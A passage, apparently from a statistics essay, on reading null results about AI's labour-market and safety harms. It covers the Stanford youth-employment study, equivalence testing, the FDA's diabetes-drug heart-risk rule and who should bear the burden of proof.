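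They describe experienced workers as showing no comparable gap. That is fair, because the interval for every older age group excludes a fall of 18%, but smaller falls that would still matter are not ruled out. For ages 26 to 30, the estimate is a fall of 4.8%, with an interval from a fall of 11.3% to a rise of 1.7%. For people over 50, the interval runs from a fall of 6.6% to a rise of 4.8%. Both are null results, but both are consistent with a fall of 5%.

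As in the deactivation trial, the difference between the groups needs its own test. The estimates for ages 22 to 25 and ages 35 to 40 differ by 18 points. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for that difference would run from about 9 to 27 points. The difference is therefore too large to put down to chance.

### Other explanations

The main objection to the Stanford result is that factors other than AI could explain it, rather than that it arose by chance. Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, and several other things affected office work between 2020 and 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

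Firms hired heavily during the pandemic, and some of the later decline could be a correction. The relative position of young people in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points above its 2018 to 2019 level by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, and that reversal was complete by November 2022. If the correction explained the whole decline, the decline should have stopped about there. It continued for more than three years, leaving young people's relative position about 17 points below its 2018 to 2019 level. Firms that hired too many people might recruit too few until enough of the surplus staff leave, but that explanation becomes less plausible with every year the decline continues.

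Interest rates began rising in March 2022 and could also explain the gap. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction work, tend to have low exposure to AI, and controlling for rate sensitivity doesn't change the estimate. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. The weak point is the measure of sensitivity, which economists derived from rate changes before 2020. It mostly reflects industries that make goods, and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software firms.

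Remote work is harder to separate from AI, because a language model can help with most jobs that people can do from home. Managers may also be reluctant to train beginners they rarely see. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. The Stanford team followed their method as closely as possible with payroll data and still found a link. Among jobs that are hard to do from home, they also found that employment of young people grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist.

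Education makes the most difference. The table shows the estimate for ages 22 to 25 under each adjustment.

| Adjustment | Change relative to least exposed jobs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9% | −25.0% to −10.8% |
| Interest rates | −17.8% | −25.8% to −9.8% |
| Remote work | −15.2% | −24.2% to −6.2% |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1% | −19.5% to +1.3% |
| All three | −8.0% | −19.2% to +3.2% |

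(The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.)

The last two rows, which control for education, are inconclusive nulls and don't show that the effect disappears. With all three adjustments, the analysis has a minimum detectable effect of about 16 points, and the interval includes a fall of 18%. Adjusting for education roughly halves the estimate and also makes it less precise, because education and exposure overlap so heavily that their effects can barely be separated in these data. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations.

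Economists also disagree about whether to adjust for education. If pandemic schooling left graduates less well prepared, employers would have hired fewer of them even without AI, and researchers should remove that effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the harm researchers are trying to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates, 18% and 9%, as the ends of a range. Even among occupations with few graduates, they found that young people's employment grew in the least exposed jobs and declined in the most exposed.

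A general slowdown in hiring could also hurt this group most. Fewer Americans have been leaving their jobs since 2022, so there are fewer vacancies. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later and depend on hiring at the ages the study covers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap at ages 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, although the younger group is small and its figures are volatile.

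### Which jobs count as exposed

All these comparisons depend on an exposure score, and researchers disagree about how to construct one. Some scores estimate what a language model could do in theory, while others count what people ask it to do. Gimbel and colleagues compared theoretical exposure with use of Anthropic's Claude, where coding and writing dominated, and Brookings reports that they found little correlation. Lawyers and doctors, for example, may have many tasks that AI could speed up but face rules and liability risks that discourage them from using it. Massenkoff and McCrory designed their measure of actual use to track this gap.

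If a score labels many unaffected jobs as exposed, it dilutes the comparison and can turn a real harm into a null result. If it also picks out jobs that were in trouble for other reasons, it can make AI appear to have caused a harm that it didn't. Trying several scores is a sensible check for both errors. The Stanford team tried five alternatives, and under each one employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of jobs while it grew in the least exposed. Their results based on use of Claude were close to those based on theoretical exposure.

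The kind of use seems to matter more than the amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed together how much people used Claude for an occupation's tasks, how often it did the tasks for them (automation), and how often it helped them do the tasks (assistance). For ages 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of automation. The estimates were a 1.6% rise for assistance and a 2.9% fall for overall use, neither of them significant. A study that measured only the amount of use could therefore average together jobs where AI replaces beginners and jobs where it assists them.

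Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes work by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, who used the government's household survey and found that unemployment had risen less in more exposed occupations. This null result also held broadly across several exposure scores. Since each team's result survived its own checks, the choice of score probably explains less of the disagreement than the choice of people and outcome. Eckhardt and Goldschlag studied unemployment among all workers, while the Stanford team studied employment among the youngest. The household survey has too few young people in each occupation to repeat the Stanford analysis well.

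According to the same Brookings article, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before AI could have had much effect on hiring.

### From ADP's clients to the whole country

Firms that use ADP are not a random sample of American employers. Large firms and manufacturers make up a larger share of the Stanford sample than of the economy as a whole, and the main version of the sample includes only firms that survived throughout. If young people moved to small new companies, the records would show a loss of jobs even though those people had only changed employers.

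Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. In the survey, employment grew 2.2 points less for the most exposed young workers than for the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, with an interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. In the ADP sample, the shortfall over the same period was 13.2 points. The survey's result is a bounded null, because its interval includes zero but excludes a shortfall as large as ADP's. The evidence therefore doesn't support applying the 19% figure to all young Americans.

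But the survey's near-zero national figure also combines large differences of opposite sign. In professional, information and financial services, exposed young workers were behind by 21.3 points (interval 7.2 to 35.3), close to the 23.1 points in the ADP data. In education, health and public administration, they were ahead by 24.5 points in the survey but behind by 7.4 in the ADP data.

Some of that advantage may be an artefact of the 2024 survey's population weights, which the Census Bureau revised after improving its estimates of migration. The Bureau advised users to compare percentages instead of totals. Counting respondents without weights increases the national shortfall from 2.2 points to 4.7, which is still well below the ADP figure. The survey supports the claim of a large gap in white-collar industries, but the size of the gap in the whole economy remains uncertain.

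Earlier versions of the Stanford team's paper led with estimates of 13% and later 16%, which adjusted for each firm's overall hiring. Those estimates became more sensitive to modelling choices after the team improved how it matched job titles to occupations. In the summary released with the new version, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the team accepts that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

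### France and Canada

Evidence from other countries can help, because their interest rates, schools and employment laws differ. *Generative AI* (2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 1,500 occupations. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the fall among people aged 21 to 29 amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year.

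The study also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported intensive use of AI and other firms, according to the summary by its publisher, the Banque de France. Fewer contracts were ending as well, so this could be a real case of the firm whose hiring and departures fall together. The two findings also come from different comparisons, one between occupations and one between firms. A reader who saw only the headcount result could conclude that nothing had happened to French workers.

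The French result supports the American pattern of reduced hiring, but it does not rule out the rival explanations. In a second article, *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), Journal du Net reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs and points out that the jobs easiest to do remotely are also the easiest to automate. The 28% measures new hires, while the Stanford 19% measures everyone employed, so the two figures are not comparable. A drop in hiring takes years to fully affect total employment.

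CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports on a Statistics Canada study suggesting that young people may be finding it harder to get a job, but that AI is not necessarily the cause. A general slowdown in hiring would also affect jobs with little exposure to AI, and someone who looked only at exposed jobs could wrongly blame AI for the whole decline.

AI could still have had an effect if hiring fell in both kinds of job, because it may have fallen further in the jobs exposed to AI. To check this, researchers need the difference between the two falls and its uncertainty interval. If that interval included the American gap, the two countries' results would be compatible.

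Earlier Canadian studies had mixed results. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. According to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*, growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, and weaker for people without a bachelor's degree than for graduates. The weaker growth among people without a degree is not what we would expect if AI mainly displaced graduates. The Bank of Canada also found no broad change in the structure of the labour market, but it saw signs that job seekers had more difficulty than in 2019 getting work in the most exposed occupations. It called these results signals, not definitive evidence.

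The hiring pattern appears in France and perhaps in Canada, although the latest Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused it there.

### False alarms from searching many groups

Anyone who divides a sample into enough groups will eventually find one that appears to have suffered. If AI harmed nobody and researchers ran 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be

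1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A critic could search by age, sex, region and occupation until some group appeared to be harmed, then report only that result. The simplest protection is to name the groups before seeing the data and give a reason for each. A single test of one group named in advance keeps its 5% false-alarm rate. Researchers who have no particular group in mind can search one half of their data and use the other half to test whatever they find.

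The Stanford project comes fairly close to this. Its first version, in August 2025, identified 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs, so the data since then test a group the team had already chosen. By the current measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Only the four-point increase is new evidence, because both figures include the shortfall that existed before the first paper.

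Researchers who test many groups can also require stronger evidence for each one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each p-value has to be below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, so it suits a first search for groups to study further.

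The Stanford analysis by age compares four levels of exposure with the lowest in each of six age groups, for a total of 24 comparisons, without adjusting for other explanations. About one would be significant by chance, and four were. A Bonferroni correction for multiple tests requires an estimate to be about 3.1 standard errors from zero. Two estimates pass, at 5.0 and 3.5, both for ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs. The other two, a fall for ages 26 to 30 and a rise for ages 41 to 49, do not. The youth gap is therefore not a product of searching through these groups, but the correction cannot show whether AI or something else caused it.

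Corrections also make real harms easier to miss. With 20 tests, the minimum detectable effect rises from 2.8 standard errors to about 3.9. If each group contains a twentieth of the sample, its standard error is also about 4.5 times that of the overall average. A company could report "no significant harm in any of 20 groups" when its test would miss, a fifth of the time, an effect on one group six times the minimum detectable effect for the whole sample. Testing each group is still worthwhile, because if all the harm fell on one of them, the corrected test could detect an effect on that group less than a third the size of the smallest one detectable from the overall average.

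Shrinkage deals with a different problem, which is that the most extreme group in a study usually looks more extreme than it is. Researchers pull each group's estimate towards the average for all groups, and pull hardest on the noisiest:

adjusted estimate = average + τ²/(τ² + SE²) × (estimate − average)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between groups, which researchers estimate from how much the results vary beyond what sampling error would produce. For the six Stanford age groups, the average is a fall of 3.6% and τ comes out at roughly 6.7 points. The estimate for ages 22 to 25 then moves from a fall of 17.9% to a fall of about 15%. If its standard error had been 10 points instead of 3.6, it would have moved to about 8%. (This is a rough calculation that treats the six estimates as independent, and six groups are few for estimating τ.)

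The method assumes that researchers had no reason to expect any one group to differ from the rest. But economists had a reason to expect beginners to differ, because beginners' work relies more on what they learned from books than on experience. Pulling their result towards that of 50-year-olds may therefore hide some of the harm. Researchers can allow for this by shrinking estimates only towards those of similar groups, such as young workers in other countries, or by publishing both the original and adjusted figures.

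## Testing whether a harm is small enough

People who cite a null result as reassurance usually mean that any harm is too small to matter. Researchers can test that claim directly with an equivalence test. They set a margin, the largest harm they would treat as negligible, and try to show that the true effect lies within it.

### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary test starts from the hypothesis that AI has no effect, so imprecise data help researchers who hope to find no effect, as Fitzgerald (2024) points out in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*. An equivalence test instead starts from the hypothesis that the effect is outside the margin, which researchers can reject only with precise data. Bilinski and Hatfield's test of earlier trends makes the same reversal.

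The standard procedure comes from a 1987 paper by Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who wanted to check whether two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream in similar amounts. Researchers run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One asks whether they can reject an effect of +M or more, where M is the margin, and the other whether they can reject an effect of −M or less. They claim equivalence only if both tests succeed, which requires

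estimate + 1.645 × SE < M  and  estimate − 1.645 × SE > −M

The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval, so the procedure amounts to checking that this interval lies inside the margin. The risk of a false claim stays at 5% even though the interval is 90% rather than 95%. The true effect cannot be both above +M and below −M, so at most one of the two tests can wrongly succeed.

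Before this, researchers often declared two drugs equivalent if the difference was not significant and the study had 80% power to detect a difference of size M. That rule can give the wrong answer. Suppose M is 1.4 points and two studies both estimate a difference of 0.7. The smaller study has a standard error of 0.5, so it has the required power and its estimate is not significant. Researchers using the rule would declare the drugs equivalent, even though the study's 90% interval reaches 1.5, which is more than M. The larger study has a standard error of 0.3, which makes the same estimate significant, so they would not declare equivalence even though the interval stops at 1.2, below M.

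For harms, one of the two tests is usually enough. A labour ministry worried about job losses doesn't need proof that AI has not reduced unemployment. It can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether

estimate + 1.645 × SE < M

Suppose a study estimates that AI raised unemployment in exposed occupations by 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4. The p-value is 0.45, so the paper would report no significant effect. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.4, or 0.96 points. The study would rule out a rise above the ministry's margin if the ministry had set it at 1 point (p = 0.04), but not if it had set it at 0.5 points (p = 0.31). Failing the test at 0.5 points does not show that unemployment rose by more than that.

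The ordinary two-sided 95% interval for this study has an upper limit of 1.08 points. A regulator who used that interval would be running the one-sided test at the 2.5% level, and would conclude that the study had not ruled out a 1-point rise. Papers therefore need to state the level of the test as well as the margin.

### How much data the test needs

If AI has no effect, researchers need a margin of at least about 2.5 standard errors (1.645 + 0.84) to have an 80% chance of passing the one-sided test. The two-sided test can fail at either end, so an 80% chance of passing it requires a 90% chance of passing at each end, which raises the minimum margin to about 2.9 standard errors (1.645 + 1.28).

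These are close to the 2.8 standard errors of a minimum detectable effect. The constant of 16 in the formula for the number of people in each group becomes about 12 for the one-sided test and 17 for the two-sided one. If unemployment stays at 3%, the numbers are as follows.

| Margin | People in each group, one-sided | People in each group, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | about 3,600 | about 5,000 |
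| 0.5 points | about 14,400 | about 20,000 |
| 0.1 points | about 360,000 | about 500,000 |

Showing that a harm is below some size takes roughly as much data as detecting a harm of that size, so researchers who must show that a harm is small do not need a much larger study. The requirement mainly stops them from getting a reassuring result with a study too small for either purpose.

The numbers hold only if the true effect is zero. If AI raises unemployment by half the margin, the true effect is only half as far from the margin, and researchers need about four times as many people. If the true harm is just under the margin, almost no study will be large enough to show that it is under.

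An equivalence test does not correct a weak comparison, and a weak comparison can help a harmful product pass. Suppose a chatbot makes its users lonelier by 0.2 SD and the margin is 0.1 SD. If chatbot use differs by only 30 percentage points between the groups, the measured effect is about 0.06 SD. With a standard error of 0.02 SD, the upper limit is 0.09 SD, so the chatbot passes. A company trying to show a benefit in an ordinary trial has a reason to make sure people use its product, whereas careless follow-up in a non-inferiority trial of harm makes the product more likely to pass. Regulators therefore need evidence that the study would have detected the harm if it existed.

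### Reporting a bound instead of a verdict

Researchers can avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one at which their result would have passed the test. In the unemployment example, this is the upper limit, 0.96 points. The Danish study gives a similar bound when it rules out earnings changes above 2%.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used this approach to test whether language models can detect changes to their own internal computations. He altered these computations in eight models while they worked and asked them whether anything had changed. He then measured how likely they were to correctly tell an altered run from an untouched one, which would be 50% by guessing. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored 50.07%. Ferrara notes that with so many trials, even a trivial advantage could be significant in an ordinary test. He instead reported the tightest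 margin that the data supported, which was 0.15 percentage points above chance.

Ferrara also checked that his method could detect the ability. He trained one model to report such changes, and in a separate test it correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 untouched ones. But the bound applies only to the models' yes-or-no answers. One model always gave the same answer but was less confident when its computations had been altered, and its confidence separated the two kinds of run 64.7% of the time. That is almost a hundred times further from chance than the bound on the answers allows.

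Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that a bound is more useful than a pass or a fail. If a test passes at a margin of 1 point, a minister learns only that the rise is below 1 point. With a bound of 0.96 points, the minister can calculate that at most about 410,000 people in the most exposed quarter of American workers have lost their jobs, and compare this with the cost of any policy. A fixed margin is suitable only if the decision depends on whether the harm is above or below one number, which Koobs and Koning think is true of few real decisions.

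Other statisticians object that a study always passes a margin calculated from its own data, so passing it proves nothing. An identical second study would pass the same margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound still holds with its stated probability, and that this guarantee is what decision makers need. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes a middle position. It calls such figures exclusion bounds, not demonstrations of equivalence, and treats a result as inconclusive if its bound is larger than any margin someone could reasonably defend.

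The guarantee fails if researchers choose the confidence level after seeing the results. In the unemployment example, the upper limit is 0.96 points at 95% confidence but 0.64 at 80%. A company that wanted to report a limit below 0.7 points could quote the lower figure and mention the 80% in a footnote. Koobs and Koning have developed a method that keeps its guarantee even if researchers choose the level afterwards.

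A bound is also worth reporting for a significant result, because an effect can be both real and negligible. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026), for example, tested whether a machine-learning conference held some authors' papers to a higher standard. Among the borderline papers it accepted, those from non-Western countries later scored 0.045 SD higher on citations. This difference was highly significant, but the data excluded a gap above about 0.06 SD. Fitzgerald criticises the common habit of running an equivalence test only after a non-significant result. Researchers who follow it would never report that this gap was small.

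### Null claims in economics journals

Fitzgerald tested how well published null results hold up. He collected 279 claims of no effect from the abstracts of articles published between 2020 and 2023 in five leading economics journals. Of these claims, 73% had no qualification such as "significant" or "meaningful". He could reproduce the evidence for 135 of the 279 claims using public data. Those 135 claims came from 81 articles and rested on 876 estimates.

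He then asked whether each estimate could exclude effects larger than a conventional "small" size. He used two versions of this margin, 0.2 SD and a partial correlation of 0.1 (partial correlation measures how closely two things move together when other factors are held constant, on a scale from −1 to 1). Both are lenient. More than a quarter of all published estimates in economics are smaller than a correlation of 0.1, so using that margin would mean treating many published effects as zero.

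For the average claim, 36% to 39% of the estimates failed the test when effects up to 0.2 SD counted as negligible, and 61% to 63% failed when the limit was a correlation of 0.1. The ranges reflect different ways of weighting claims and articles. The 62 researchers in Fitzgerald's survey considered a failure rate of 11% to 13% acceptable but predicted 35% to 38%, so they already distrusted these claims. Lowering the failure rate for correlations to 13% would require counting a correlation of 0.32 as negligible, and that is larger than almost three-quarters of published effects.

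Imprecision caused more of the failures than large estimates did. About a third of the estimates had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD. The test shows that the articles lacked the evidence for what their abstracts claimed. Fitzgerald concludes that many of the null claims are probably false negatives, but the test can't establish that, because a truly negligible effect will also fail if researchers estimate it imprecisely.

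The same figures also count against dismissing all null results. More than 60% of the estimates passed at 0.2 SD, and most had at least 80% power to detect an effect of that size. Abadie argues in *Statistical Non-Significance in Empirical Economics* that a non-significant result from a large data set can be highly informative, and often more so than a significant one.

### Where a margin comes from

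Choosing the margin, the largest harm that counts as negligible, is harder than doing the statistics. In *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, Campbell and Gustafson explain that hardly any study can pass if the margin is too small, and that passing means nothing if it is too large.

One way to set the margin is to work out how large the harm must be before acting on it is worth the cost. Suppose a retraining programme costs $2 billion a year and would prevent half of any unemployment that AI causes, and each unemployed person costs society $20,000 a year. The programme breaks even if AI has put 200,000 people out of work. If they were all among the 43 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, unemployment in that group would rise by 0.47 percentage points, which could serve as the margin. Anthropic's study of unemployment would have needed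 about seven times as much data to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise that large if AI had no effect. A different programme would imply a different margin, so whether the study is reassuring depends on the decision being made.

For rare disasters, regulators can start from the amount of risk that society accepts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected yearly harm from attacks as the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage if it does. Subtracting the harm that would happen without AI gives the harm that AI adds. A limit on this added harm implies a limit on how much AI may improve an attacker's chances.

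The margin is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If society accepted an additional $5 billion a year, AI could raise attackers' success by at most 1%. That margin would be 5% if cybercrime costs $100 billion and 0.5% if it costs $1 trillion, a tenfold difference that could easily determine whether a model passes. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

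California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures describe the size of an event but not its probability, and nobody can turn them into a margin without both. AI companies have promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, but Anterola and colleagues call the resulting thresholds ad hoc and find little justification for them.

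Researchers who can't work out the costs or the accepted risk often use a convention, such as 0.2 SD for a small effect. Fitzgerald used one to make results from many studies comparable, but he warns against using it to settle an individual question. An average rise in loneliness of 0.2 SD could mean that a chatbot had made a tenth of its users severely lonely, which few people would call negligible.

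Whoever runs the study will also be tempted to choose a margin wide enough for it to pass. Fitzgerald cites strong evidence that medical researchers do this. Fixing the margin in advance helps, but a company can still register one that is too wide. Fitzgerald recommends asking independent experts or the people affected for the smallest effect that would matter to them, and using the median answer. People who would bear the harm may well give a lower figure than people who would profit from the product, so the choice of whom to ask can affect the result as much as the calculation does.

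### The rule for diabetes drugs

The FDA's 2008 rule for diabetes drugs shows what happens when a regulator fixes a margin for a whole industry. In 2007, two researchers pooled 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and estimated that it raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%, with an interval from 3% to 98%. Before the rule, drug companies only had to show that a new diabetes drug lowered blood sugar. Heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes, so a drug could meet that requirement and still raise patients' risk of dying.

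From December 2008, the FDA recommended that companies compare heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease between patients taking a new drug and a control group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could sell the drug but usually had to run another trial to bring it below 1.3. The agency added that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the interval ended below 1.8.

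The 1.3 limit required far more evidence than the 1.8 limit. When two groups are the same size and have E heart events between them, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√E. A company with a harmless drug would therefore need about 122 events for a 90% chance of passing at 1.8, and about 611 at 1.3. One pre-approval trial of semaglutide was planned to include at least 122. The FDA (2018) gave the following counts for three drugs whose first trials predated the rule. The upper limits are rough calculations of the risk ratio each count could exclude if the drug had no effect and the groups were the same size.

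| Drug | Events in the original trials | Upper limit | Events in the later heart trial | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1.9 | 1,222 | 1.12 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1.9 | 1,302 | 1.11 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 2.5 | 621 | 1.17 |

With only the original trials, the companies could have reported no significant increase in heart attacks for a drug that doubled them.

The harm allowed by a limit of 1.3 is not obviously negligible either. In the saxagliptin trial, about 3.5 patients in 100 had a heart event each year, so a drug just under the limit would cause about one additional event a year for every 100 patients. Most of the FDA's outside advisers had considered a limit between 1.2 and 1.4 reasonable. With a limit of 1.1, a company would have needed more than 4,600 events, so the choice of 1.3 probably reflected what a trial could achieve as well as what patients would accept.

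By 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs. None had increased the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and death from heart disease, and several had reduced it. The FDA approved one of them, empagliflozin, specifically to prevent deaths from heart disease (Turner, 2020, *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*). The agency had meanwhile become much less concerned about rosiglitazone after a re-examination of a large trial, and in 2015 it removed the last special restrictions on the drug.

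In March 2020 the FDA proposed replacing the rule, citing these results in the Federal Register (2020). Under the new draft, companies would no longer all have to rule out a fixed degree of heart risk. They would instead need a minimum amount of patient data on each drug, including at least 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials and at least 600 patients with heart disease. Meeting these minimums would not guarantee that the data could rule out any particular degree of risk.

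The eight large trials found effects that nobody had required companies to look for. More patients on saxagliptin than in the control group went to hospital with heart failure, and in trials of another drug more patients had amputations. Doctors also learned that some diabetes drugs protect the heart. Critics of the rule can say that the trials searched for a harm that none of the drugs caused, but the results can't show whether the rule was unnecessary, because companies may have abandoned riskier drugs when they knew they would have to test them.

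### Who must prove what

Nobody applies such a rule to AI models, and people disagree about whether anyone should. Some want developers to show, before releasing a model, that its harm is below a stated margin. Others think this would block useful products by demanding evidence that nobody can supply.

Incentives are part of the case for putting the burden of proof on developers. Developers decide what to test, hold most of the data and profit from a release, while other people bear much of the harm. A developer gains from small studies and from keeping its data private when critics have to prove harm, but it gains from large studies when it has to prove safety, as the diabetes trials showed.

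Some developers and their advisers already argue this way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a workflow in which an AI model and a human evaluate bids for contracts together. In 200 synthetic cases, this pair made inconsistent decisions 0.2 percentage points less often than two humans did, and the paper concludes that the AI system is clearly no worse. A difference that small in 200 cases cannot establish this. If about 10% of decisions were inconsistent and the two sets of decisions were independent, the upper confidence limit on the difference would be almost 5 points worse. A regulator who asks for proof of "no worse" without setting a margin is likely to get an ordinary null result presented as that proof.

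The objection about impossible evidence is strongest for rare harms. Suppose a company had to show that its chatbot raised the suicide rate by less than 20%. Even if the chatbot had no effect, the company would need about 2.2 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of showing this. It may have enough users, but it can't easily keep a comparison group away from every other chatbot, and it doesn't know which users have died. A regulator who set the margin below Kaur's limit for affordable safety tests would effectively ban the product.

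A further problem is that most AI models are out of date within about two years. The diabetes trials followed patients for that long, but the drugs did not change during the trials. The laboratory trial of novices took more than a year and still could not rule out a doubling of their success rate.

These objections apply more to some harms than to others. A developer can measure common harms, such as bad medical advice or lower wellbeing among ordinary users, with a few thousand people in a few weeks. It is hard to see why the public should have to prove harms like these. For extremely rare harms, a regulator would have to accept other evidence, such as tests of whether safeguards stop skilled attackers, but it should still say in advance what evidence would be enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for listing only "potential" tests of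 its safeguards, and suggests that it describe what evidence would be sufficient.

The FDA's two limits are a partial compromise. The looser limit, applied before release, keeps out products that do great harm, and the company then collects the data for the tighter one while people use the product. This works only if someone can withdraw a product that fails to meet the tighter limit, so it doesn't work for models that anyone can download.

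The FDA also asked its advisers whether to require evidence ruling out heart risk for every new drug, or only for drugs with some warning sign. Waiting for a sign saves money and time, but it could miss harmful drugs because small early studies rarely produce one. Those of alogliptin, for example, recorded only 18 heart events.

### The costs of being wrong

In the unemployment example, nobody could show either that AI had raised unemployment or that any rise was below 0.5 points. When the evidence is inconclusive like this, whoever has the burden of proof loses, so assigning the burden means deciding which mistake is worse.

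The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison requires stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

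The conventional error rates imply such a judgement, although few researchers make it deliberately. Fitzgerald notes that accepting a 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of a false negative implies that false positives are four times as bad. In an ordinary study of harm, this means a false alarm counts as four times as bad as a missed danger. An equivalence test at the same levels reverses the ratio, because the 5% now limits the risk of clearing a harmful product.

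Someone who can judge how bad each mistake would be can do better than either convention. If clearing a harmful product is k times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a product is worth clearing only if its chance of being harmful is below 1/(1 + k). The limit is 50% for a writing assistant, if k is 1, but k might be 999 for a model that might help people make a virus, which lowers the limit to 0.1%.

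Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Koobs and Koning similarly propose that researchers publish a bound and let each decision maker judge how serious a mistake would be. This removes much of the argument about margins, but someone still has to choose the confidence level.

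In 2000, Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices researchers make long before they report a result. One of her examples was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were ambiguous. Someone who fears missing a danger more than needless regulation is more likely to decide that an ambiguous slide shows a tumour.

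Safety tests of AI models involve the same kind of judgement. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 independent conversations and find no clearly harmful replies but five doubtful ones. The upper limit on the rate of harm is 0.3% if they count the five as harmless and about 1.05% if they count them as harmful. With a margin of 0.5%, whether the model passes depends on how they classify those five replies.

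## How far a null result should change a belief

A rule such as "release the model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 0.1%" needs a probability. A confidence interval doesn't supply one, and neither does an equivalence test, because both describe how a procedure would perform over many repetitions. To get from a null result to the probability of a harm, a reader also has to say how likely the harm seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two:

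odds of harm after the result = odds of harm before it × likelihood ratio

A belief of 50% means odds of 1, and a belief of 20% means odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the harm exists, divided by its probability if the harm doesn't exist.

### Updating on "no significant effect"

Suppose a reader learns only that a study found no significant effect. If a harm of a given size exists, the probability of that result is 1 − power. If there is no effect, a test at the 5% level gives a null result 95% of the time. So

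likelihood ratio = (1 − power)/0.95

The laboratory trial of novices had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Its null result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.64/0.95, or 0.67. Someone who gave a benefit of that size a 50% chance before the trial should now give it a 40% chance. If the power had been 90%, a null result would have lowered that chance to about 10%.

| Power | Likelihood ratio | Belief of 10% becomes | Belief of 50% becomes | Belief of 90% becomes |
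|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (Wide, for a 3% fall in employment) | 0.93 | 9% | 48% | 89% |
| 36% (laboratory trial, odds doubled) | 0.67 | 7% | 40% | 86% |
| 73% (laboratory trial, odds tripled) | 0.28 | 3% | 22% | 72% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1% | 10% | 49% |

Even after a well-powered null result, two reasonable people can disagree widely. In the bottom row, someone who was nearly convinced of the harm is now undecided, while someone who doubted it has almost dismissed it.

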